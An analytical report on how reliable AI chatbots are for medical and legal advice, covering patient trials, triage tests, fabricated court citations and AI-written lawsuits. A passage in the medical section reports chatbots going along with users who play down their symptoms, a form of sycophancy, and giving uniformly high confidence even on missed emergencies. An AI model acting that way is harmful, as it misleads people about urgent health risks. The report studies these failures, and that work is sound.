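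Roper replies that people have swapped media owners for AI companies that have no interest at all in speaking truth to power, and he notes that Google has begun testing its own rewrites of publishers' headlines. "No interest at all" seems too strong, given the commercial reasons for accuracy that Williams lists, but those reasons cover only the mistakes that customers notice. If a company steered people towards a particular law firm or drug, few of them could tell.

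Part of Williams's case still holds after these replies. There is good reason to think that chatbots will be more reliable than social media on questions with a settled answer, but much less reason to think they will match a professional who examines the patient or asks about the fence, and who can lose her licence.

### People with no one to bypass

Many people who ask chatbots for advice would never have seen a professional. The Susskinds say most people and institutions lack access to first-rate professionals, "or indeed any professionals". For others, the obstacle is embarrassment or disapproval more than money. *‘We have the internet in our hands’*, a paper about college students in Bangladesh, suggests that young people can benefit from using phones to learn about sexual and reproductive health without going through official or unofficial gatekeepers.

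A comparison with the no-advice baseline shows when AI would reduce mistakes overall. Suppose a share q of the people with some problem would have consulted a professional, and professionals' clients end up with the wrong answer at a rate p. Everyone else would have asked a friend, searched the web or done nothing, with a higher error rate n. Without AI, the average error rate is:

qp + (1 − q)n

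If everyone uses AI instead, the rate is simply a, the error rate of people who rely on AI. AI therefore reduces errors when a is less than qp + (1 − q)n, which rearranges to:

q < (n − a) / (n − p)

Suppose professionals are wrong 10 percent of the time, people with no adviser 50 percent and AI 30 percent. The threshold is then (50 − 30) / (50 − 10), or one half. AI reduces errors if fewer than half of its users would otherwise have seen a professional, and increases them if more than half would have.

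| Share who would have seen a professional | Errors per 100 people without AI | Errors per 100 people with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 42 | 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 18 | 30 |

The same chatbot prevents 12 errors per 100 people in the top row and causes 12 in the bottom row. So its error rate alone is not enough to tell whether AI advice is good or bad for the public. The answer will probably differ between a dispute over a small debt, where few people hire a lawyer, and chest pain, where most people should and often do see a doctor.

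The formula assumes that everyone switches to AI, which is unlikely. If only half of the professionals' clients switched, the threshold would rise to two-thirds. If none did, AI would reduce errors whenever it was better than no adviser. Better AI would also raise the threshold. At an error rate of 20 percent, the threshold would be three-quarters, and at a rate below 10 percent, AI would make fewer errors than the professionals.

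However, people tend to save professionals for serious problems, so a chatbot's errors may do more harm to those who leave a professional than to those who had none. If each error in the first group were twice as harmful, and everyone switched, the threshold would fall to one-third. The formula also leaves out accountability. Someone who leaves a lawyer for a chatbot gives up the right to sue for malpractice, which someone without a lawyer didn't have to begin with.

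The rates can also change over time, and the news record makes this the most worrying weakness of the formula. Even loyal readers got a worse paper once the advertisers had left. If enough clients with simple problems leave, professionals may become scarcer or more careless, which would affect even people who never use a chatbot.

### Six predictions

The differences between news and advice weaken some of the mechanisms and leave others mostly intact. The six predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms that remain, adjusted for those differences. The writers who compare the professions with journalism don't make these predictions in this form. Most of the predictions could come true even if Williams is right that chatbots spread expert opinion.

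1. Misleading or incomplete advice will do more harm in total than outright fabrication. Accurate but misleading vaccine stories did far more damage than fake ones because many more people saw them. A fabricated citation (a reference to a case or study that doesn't exist) is embarrassing, but anyone who looks it up can catch it. An answer that explains a tenant's rights correctly and leaves out the deadline for using them is much harder to catch. The prediction fails if most of the measured harm comes from invented cases and invented facts.

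2. Professionals' own standards will slip under pressure of time and price. Newspapers short of money cut the editors who caught mistakes. A lawyer whose clients can get a free draft elsewhere has to charge less, and she will be tempted to use the same software and read its work quickly. But the Susskinds point out that technology can also help professionals work more efficiently. If professionals who use AI make no more errors than before, this prediction is wrong.

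3. Some of the costs will fall on third parties, such as courts. Taxpayers who never bought a newspaper still paid higher interest after it closed. Likewise, a man who drafts his own lawsuit with a chatbot saves a lawyer's fee, but a judge has to read the result and his opponent has to answer it. People who work out whether AI advice is worthwhile from the user's savings alone will miss this.

4. Nobody will take responsibility for bad advice unless the law assigns it. Platforms didn't take on an editor's duties, and American law mostly didn't make them. The analogy is weaker here, because each chatbot has an identifiable company behind it, and a company might accept responsibility voluntarily to win customers' trust. If several large ones do so without legal pressure, the news record was a poor guide.

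5. People will bypass professionals more slowly where they need permission to act. This prediction comes from a difference between the cases, since editors never had control over action. Because people can file their own lawsuits, lawyers should lose control over individuals' court cases sooner than doctors lose control over drugs. Where regulators remove the need for permission, bypass should speed up.

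6. Work that depends on a cross-subsidy will shrink, while control gathers in a few firms, as happened in news. Law and medicine will follow only if easy, profitable cases really do pay for something else, such as free work for poor clients or the training of beginners. A surgeon who charges for each operation loses nothing when people ask a chatbot about their colds. A small law firm that lives on simple wills could lose most of its income.

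## How reliable AI medical advice is in patients' hands

The first of the six predictions was that misleading or incomplete advice will do more total harm than outright fabrication. Testing this in medicine, as with the vaccine stories on Facebook, requires knowing how many people get the advice and how it affects them. Researchers know a good deal about how many people get it but much less about its effects.

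### Who asks, and what they do next

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 34 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Twenty-two percent used them to learn more about a diagnosis a doctor had already given, which is close to what Page hopes will keep experts honest.

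A survey by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found a similar total. Of its respondents, 32 percent had asked a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year, but 80 percent had asked a health professional and 68 percent had used a search engine.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT healthcare questions each day in January. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* gives a later OpenAI figure of more than 300 million people a week. OpenAI counts questions about insurance and healthy habits as health questions, so the number of people asking about a worrying symptom must be much smaller.

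In KFF's poll, 58 percent of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider about it, compared with 42 percent of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of the others presumably got better or had nothing wrong with them. But 19 percent of users, and 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000, said a major reason for asking a chatbot was that they couldn't afford to see anyone. These are the people for whom it makes the most sense to compare a chatbot's advice with no advice at all.

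In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 14 percent of recent users of AI for health information said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27 percent said they didn't want one, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). The larger group is closer to bypassing doctors by choice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. So the typical user could probably see a doctor, which makes it harder for chatbots to reduce errors overall.

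Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of users considered the information at least somewhat helpful. But medical advice is a credence good, meaning that people often can't judge its quality even after using it, so these ratings are weak evidence of its accuracy.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the largest test so far of what ordinary people do with a medical chatbot. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each got a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

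Each person worked through one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right option. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and participants got credit for naming any condition on the list.

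The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right service in 56.3 percent. When participants typed the messages, the models named a relevant condition much less often.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service from the full scenario |
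| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were worse still. No more than 34.5 percent of answers in any of the three chatbot groups included a relevant condition. The control group managed more than 40 percent, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing the right service, with 43 percent of answers correct, compared with the 20 percent that guessing would give. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

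The fall from 95 percent to under 35 is the study's most quoted result, but it probably overstates the problem. One matching condition was enough to score, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots had suggested 2.21 in the conversations. The choice of service is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. The gap there between models and participants was about 13 points, though for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

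When given the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. One appeared in about 69 percent of conversations with participants, and in less than 35 percent of the participants' final answers. These averages suggest that a little over half of the total drop came after the chatbot had already named a relevant condition. About 34 percent of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with about 39 percent of those the participants listed, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

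### One headache, two answers

Two participants had the scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Science News reports that both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help at once. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could have killed a real patient.

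The missing fact was that the pain came on suddenly. Doctors ask about this because a headache that reaches its worst within seconds or minutes suggests a bleed, while a migraine usually builds up. Someone without medical training has no particular reason to think "suddenly" matters more than "terrible". In a random sample of 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked.

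But the omission only partly explains GPT-4o's poor advice. The symptoms it was given, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, were already a reason to get urgent care because they can also mean meningitis. Yet a fact-checker would mark nothing in the advice as false, since resting in a dark room is sensible for a migraine. The first prediction is about this kind of error.

Standard tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. In some scenarios, people using a model scored below 20 percent, even though the model alone scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about the same conditions. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second AI model told to play a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

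The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might try harder or might panic, and would know how the headache started without reading a description of it. The scenarios also covered mainly common conditions, for which web searches probably help most.

Bean and colleagues say on their website that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with web searches or their own judgement. Their results support this for naming conditions, but they found no measurable difference between people with and without chatbots in choosing where to seek care. That choice matters more, because a patient who goes to hospital mistaken about their condition still gets examined.

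In the trial, the error rates with AI (a) and with no professional (n) were about the same for choosing a service, so the threshold in the previous section's formula is about zero. These chatbots would not have helped people with no doctor to ask, and would have made things worse for anyone who used one instead of a more reliable doctor. However, the trial tested models from 2024, and AI companies have replaced them several times since.

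### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with models from 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial with real patients, run through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compares a chatbot with minimal instructions to AI agents designed to prepare people for an appointment. Because every patient gets some form of AI, the trial can show which kind is better but not whether either is better than a search engine or a handwritten list.

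Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from tests of their answers that don't involve patients. The most favourable comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company asked physicians to write replies to a set of health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated 3,500 replies from the physicians and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users of ChatGPT got in May 2026, above the physicians and the older models. The model missed fewer warning signs than the physicians and more often asked for missing information.

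OpenAI tested its own product on conversations it had selected, so the result calls for some caution. Still, it would be odd to dismiss it, since practising physicians did the rating and models have improved quickly in most other fields.

An independent test of another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026, had much worse results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well it handles triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and tried each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. According to DHInsights (2026), it also recommended seeing a doctor in roughly 65 percent of non-urgent cases.

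*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' own New York hospital group, Mount Sinai, reports that ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes. But in an asthma case, it advised waiting even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure. It also displayed suicide helpline messages more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

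Newspapers and doctors' websites widely repeated the 52 percent figure, but it is much less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data and found that the figure rests on only four of the 60 cases and two diagnoses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood from a lack of insulin). Of the 33 responses that weren't urgent enough, 28 were about asthma. The physician who audited their study didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

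The original test also resembled an exam, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied how the patient described the problem and whether the model answered with a letter or in ordinary prose.

| How the case was put and answered | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Answers not urgent enough, four emergencies |
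| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50 percent is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, often the same day. For a diabetic with no test results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The scoring scale had no category for conditional advice, so this counted as a miss.

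In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only four of 25 runs when it had to pick a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could write freely. A rate that depends this much on the answer format is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss real emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they can't tell how much the format changed the advice and how much it changed only the score.

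Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a conditional plan a reasonable first reply, since a chatbot's user can check her glucose and report the number. About 60 percent of the prose answers included such a condition. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use a correct suggestion that was on their screen, which gives some reason to doubt that patients will carry out these plans. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask its questions and get scripted answers. That would measure whether models ask good questions, but not whether frightened people answer them well or follow the advice.

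Other tests of recent models also found that their answers were good on average but sometimes dangerous. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was or left out warning signs, mostly in acute cases.

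So models have got better at answering clearly written questions. We don't know whether the gap between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it has narrowed, because measuring that requires human users. It has probably narrowed somewhat, since a model that asks for missing details should recover some of what the Oxford participants failed to mention. Asking for details would help less with the larger part of the loss, where the chatbot named the right condition and the person didn't pick it, unless newer models also give fewer and better-ranked suggestions.

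### Omitted facts, false premises and guesses

Chatbots give bad medical advice in at least three ways. One is when the user leaves out a fact, as in the headache case. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews an experiment in which Zada and colleagues deliberately gave ChatGPT-4 incomplete descriptions, like those people type when they try to diagnose themselves. Evaluators judged only 31 percent of its 94 responses correct. ChatGPT-4 is an old model, but no model can account for a symptom the user doesn't mention, so the best it can do is ask about missing details.

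Companies are trying to supply some of the facts automatically. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets eligible American users connect their medical records and health data from Apple devices. This should help with things people forget, such as last year's kidney test or the name of a pill. It wouldn't have helped the man with the headache, because medical records don't show how suddenly a pain began an hour ago.

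On the other hand, people may tell a chatbot things they'd keep from a doctor, such as how much they drink. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18 percent of adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

A chatbot may also pick up false health claims, which are common online, from its training text or from pages it finds in a search. Searching the web doesn't clearly solve the problem. Command R+, the only model in the Oxford trial that searched the web, named a relevant condition less often than the other two when given the full scenarios, though it may have been a weaker model in other respects.

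The false claim can also come from the conversation. In some versions of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, someone played the symptoms down. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that this multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. A 10 percent chance of such advice, for example, would have risen to about 57 percent. A worried man whose wife says he's making a fuss may well tell the chatbot so. A doctor would probably discount her opinion, knowing that spouses are often wrong about symptoms. The chatbot's error resembles the flattery that worries Matthews, except that the chatbot goes along with reassurance instead of praise.

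Finally, a chatbot can guess when it doesn't know, and its stated confidence does little to help people tell a guess from a well-founded answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots gave a high rating 95.6 percent of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed. One of the Oxford participants, asked to justify a choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

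Chatbots sometimes invent medical information. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, named the misuse of chatbots the top health-technology hazard of 2026, and its examples include chatbots that invented body parts. Such inventions may be getting rarer. OpenAI monitors real conversations for possible factual errors and says the share of health answers with at least one fell by 71 percent in two months. It doesn't give the share itself, so nobody outside the company knows how many such answers remain among the billions of health messages it handles each week.

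Most of the dangerous failures in these studies were omissions or misjudged urgency, roughly in line with the first prediction. But the studies don't yet properly test that prediction. Triage tests score only how urgent the advice was, so they can detect hardly any other kind of failure. A chatbot that made up a disease but sent the patient to the right hospital would get full marks. None of the studies measured harm to real patients, either. A proper test would need something like the calculation that Allen and colleagues made for vaccine stories.

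### Doctors' mistakes, with and without AI

Doctors make mistakes too. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Stories like this show that doctors can miss things a chatbot catches, but not how often, because newspapers have little reason to report cases in which the chatbot was wrong and the first doctor was right.

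Comparing error rates fairly is difficult because doctors disagree about what counts as an error. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their auditing physician about 15 answers already in dispute, the level of care the physician thought right fell within the test's accepted range only six times. These were unusually hard cases, so doctors must agree more often than that in general. The Oxford team avoided the problem by rewriting each scenario until three doctors were unanimous. This gave the trial a clear right answer for each scenario but left out cases where a second doctor would have told the patient something different.

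Ideally, researchers would send similar patients to doctors and to chatbots and then track their health. OpenAI's panel comes closer to this, but it judged written replies, not patients' health. A doctor who can press on a patient's abdomen also has information that neither the chatbot nor the physicians in OpenAI's test had.

Patients may also get AI's help through a doctor who uses it, but in two studies that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians who didn't. Lack of medical training therefore doesn't fully explain the trouble in the Oxford trial, since doctors also fail to make use of correct advice. These studies also used older AI, and they tested accuracy on set cases, so they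 didn't measure how often doctors in ordinary practice stop a bad suggestion from reaching a patient.

Supervision also changes which mistakes are tolerable. Jia, Omar and colleagues (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, 2026) ran a triage test on OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for physicians, and found that it tended to recommend more care rather than less. A physician can ignore an overcautious suggestion. A patient alone at home is more likely to go to hospital, and if millions of people did that, emergency departments would fill with healthy people. The Oxford researchers looked for this effect among chatbot users and found no significant sign of it.

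### Search engines as the alternative

For many people, the real alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can emphasize severe or unlikely conditions and make anxious people more anxious. They are also fragmented and often inconsistent. But the inconsistency may be useful, because a person who finds two websites that disagree learns that the question isn't settled. A chatbot combines its sources into one answer, which can hide the disagreement.

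People do seem to check chatbots less than other online health sources. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Only 19 percent of those 63 had checked the chatbot's answers against another source, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. The share who had followed the advice, 48 percent, was also lower, so they may have skipped checking because they didn't plan to rely on the answer. With only 63 people, these percentages are imprecise, and habits have probably changed since early 2025.

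The choice between searching and asking a chatbot is also disappearing. KFF notes that much of the public may be getting health information from AI without meaning to, because search results now include AI summaries. The Oxford control group searched in 2024. If researchers repeated the trial today and told the control group to do whatever they normally do at home, many of them would read an AI's answer too.

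## How reliable AI legal advice is and what it does to courts

Most people with a civil legal problem have no lawyer to bypass. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal legal-aid money in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. People described these problems themselves, and a lawyer would presumably have told some of them that they had no case. But lawyers also seem to be scarce in court. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference said three-quarters of litigants appear without one.

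By the formula given earlier, a chatbot only a little better than no adviser should do more good in law than in medicine, where most people do see a doctor. Courts keep records of what people file, so law is also a good place to test two of the six predictions: that professionals' own standards will slip, and that some of the harm will fall on third parties.

### What the accuracy tests cover

In 2023, GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam with a score at about the 75th percentile of recent candidates, according to research cited in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, but an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, whereas a lawyer has to get them from the client.

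Researchers have also tested legal research tools made for lawyers, which look up documents in a database before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools "hallucinated" at rates of 17 to 33 percent, meaning they stated something false or cited a source that didn't support the answer. Those tools are now at least two generations old, so the rates are probably lower today.

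In a newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had models write briefs using real case law and federal court records. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

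The first prediction, about misleading or incomplete advice, concerned mistakes like these. Anyone can catch an invented case with a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million real ones. But suppose a tenant's brief reads well and cites only real cases, yet wrongly concedes that her landlord served notice on time, and she loses her home. Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch an error like this, and self-represented litigants don't have a lawyer.

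All of these tests concern work that lawyers do. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for independent testing that would also cover areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot. The most useful test would be a legal version of the Oxford trial. Tenants or employees would use a chatbot, and lawyers would then grade their decisions. Without a test like this, any figure for how often people go wrong when they rely on AI for a legal problem is a guess.

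### How invented cases get past lawyers

In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A citation is little more than two names, a volume and a page number, so a chatbot could easily produce a convincing fake without looking anything up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions from around the world that involve material invented by AI. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800, roughly a third, involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations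 Tracker*).

Charlotin's database records real material that someone misrepresented as well as fabricated material. The entry for one Maryland lawsuit, for example, lists one fabricated precedent, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four real items that were misdescribed. It lists the use of AI only as "implied". The database includes only problems that a judge noticed and wrote about, so it misses every fake that nobody caught.

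The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases there are "all things considered". But some of the fall may be due to cases that haven't been found yet. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the current total leaves 944 earlier cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, more than 230 of those earlier cases were found only after 2025 ended, and the figures for 2026 will probably grow in the same way.

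Even so, the rate per use of AI has very likely dropped, because lawyers now use it much more. In a survey Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

Lawyers have to check their citations, but some recent cases suggest that they still miss fakes partly because they may not realise they are using AI. A lawyer who would never ask a chatbot for a precedent may still copy one from an AI answer at the top of a search results page. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports that a senior British prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court in 2026, and that the *Guardian* understood it came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

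Another reason is that lawyers check the wording without reading the case. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own rules on AI and had trained over 200 people. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but didn't punish the firm. Lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases (Masnick, 2026, *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*).

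It probably also matters that an invented case tends to support what the lawyer hoped to argue. She has no reason to be suspicious of it, and reading it properly would take much longer than generating it did. Opposing lawyers have an incentive to check it. In a Los Angeles lawsuit, a former homeowner's lawyers found invented cases in filings by the insurer State Farm, whose lawyers then admitted that AI had produced them, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026).

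Courts have responded with punishments and new rules. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay his opponents up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases in Nevada County (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). UNC Law Library mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to do that, so the rule mostly makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

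These cases show that some lawyers file things they haven't read. They are weaker evidence for the second prediction, that standards are slipping, because nobody kept a comparable count of lawyers who misdescribed cases before chatbots existed. The predicted cause, pressure on prices, also fits poorly. Prosecutors have no clients to lose to a free chatbot, and State Farm can afford careful lawyers. Convenience seems a better explanation, because these lawyers had the means to check their filings and didn't, whereas newspapers cut their copy editors because they ran out of money.

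### Counting AI-written lawsuits

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) slightly misstates the findings of two recent studies when it says they found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by self-represented litigants.

The figure of 18 percent comes from Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, two doctoral students in the United States. They randomly selected 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The detector flagged 1 percent of the complaints from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. But the sample includes complaints written by lawyers. With only 200 documents a year, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

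The complaints came from a public archive that relies on uploads from its users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. The archive therefore has few complaints by self-represented people. If they use AI more than lawyers do, their rate is higher than 18 percent, but the study didn't measure it.

Pangram doesn't disclose exactly how its detector works, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy rely on didn't include legal documents. Shah and Levy have a fairly good answer. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed between 2019 and 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. So false alarms are rare, at least for complaints like those in the archive. But some detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and the sample probably includes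 few of them, so false alarms could be more common for that group.

Missed AI text is likely to be the bigger problem. The benchmark found that Pangram missed between 0.5 and 3.8 percent of AI text, but people edit what a chatbot gives them, which can make it harder to detect. Georgetown Law cites a study of AI detection in which paraphrasing cut the success rate from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The real share of complaints with AI-written text is therefore more likely above Shah and Levy's figures than below them.

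In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025 in two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. AI prose tends to have sentences of similar length, a more varied vocabulary and frequent use of certain words. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on these three features and flagged it if its average rank was above the 75th percentile.

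Some people write like that without any help, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that the method would have flagged before ChatGPT. That left 13.9 percent of freely written complaints and 4.3 percent of those on the courts' standard forms, which have less room for a chatbot's prose. Both figures are averages since November 2022, including the first months, when few litigants had tried a chatbot. They are estimates for a group and can't show who used AI. Perhaps a fifth or more of the flagged complaints are false alarms.

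Cohen-Sasson points out that the flagged share closely tracked the growing number of ChatGPT users. This is weak support, because almost anything that grew between 2023 and 2025 would also track that number. The better evidence is that the three features now appear together in the same complaint in 8.3 percent of cases, up from 2.1 percent.

Federal courts hear only a small part of American litigation. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study of two California counties, which found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors for legal language, and their figure includes lawyers' work. Their method also differed from the one used for federal courts, so the figure doesn't show that AI is twice as common in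 state courts as in federal ones.

### More suits, and how they end

From 2005 to 2022, federal courts received about 23,200 civil cases a year in which someone other than a prisoner represented themselves. Shah and Levy count 27,370 such cases in the 2023 fiscal year, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2026 total had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). These cases made up 16.8 percent of filings in 2025, up from around 11 percent over the previous two decades.

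The number of cases with lawyers on both sides barely changed, so there is little sign that people are dropping their lawyers to sue with a chatbot, although new clients could have replaced the ones who left. The simplest explanation is that most of the new plaintiffs wouldn't otherwise have sued. Cohen-Sasson also found that 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people appearing in the data for the first time, compared with 70 percent of the other complaints, so a few serial litigants can't explain the rise.

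Georgetown Law argues that hard times may be responsible for the rise in self-represented lawsuits, because household debt has grown and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled to 39,167. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived because they were poor also fell, from 42 to 36 percent. Estimates of the rise around the Great Recession run from 13 to 42 percent, depending on the years and the source, and even the highest is only about half the recent increase.

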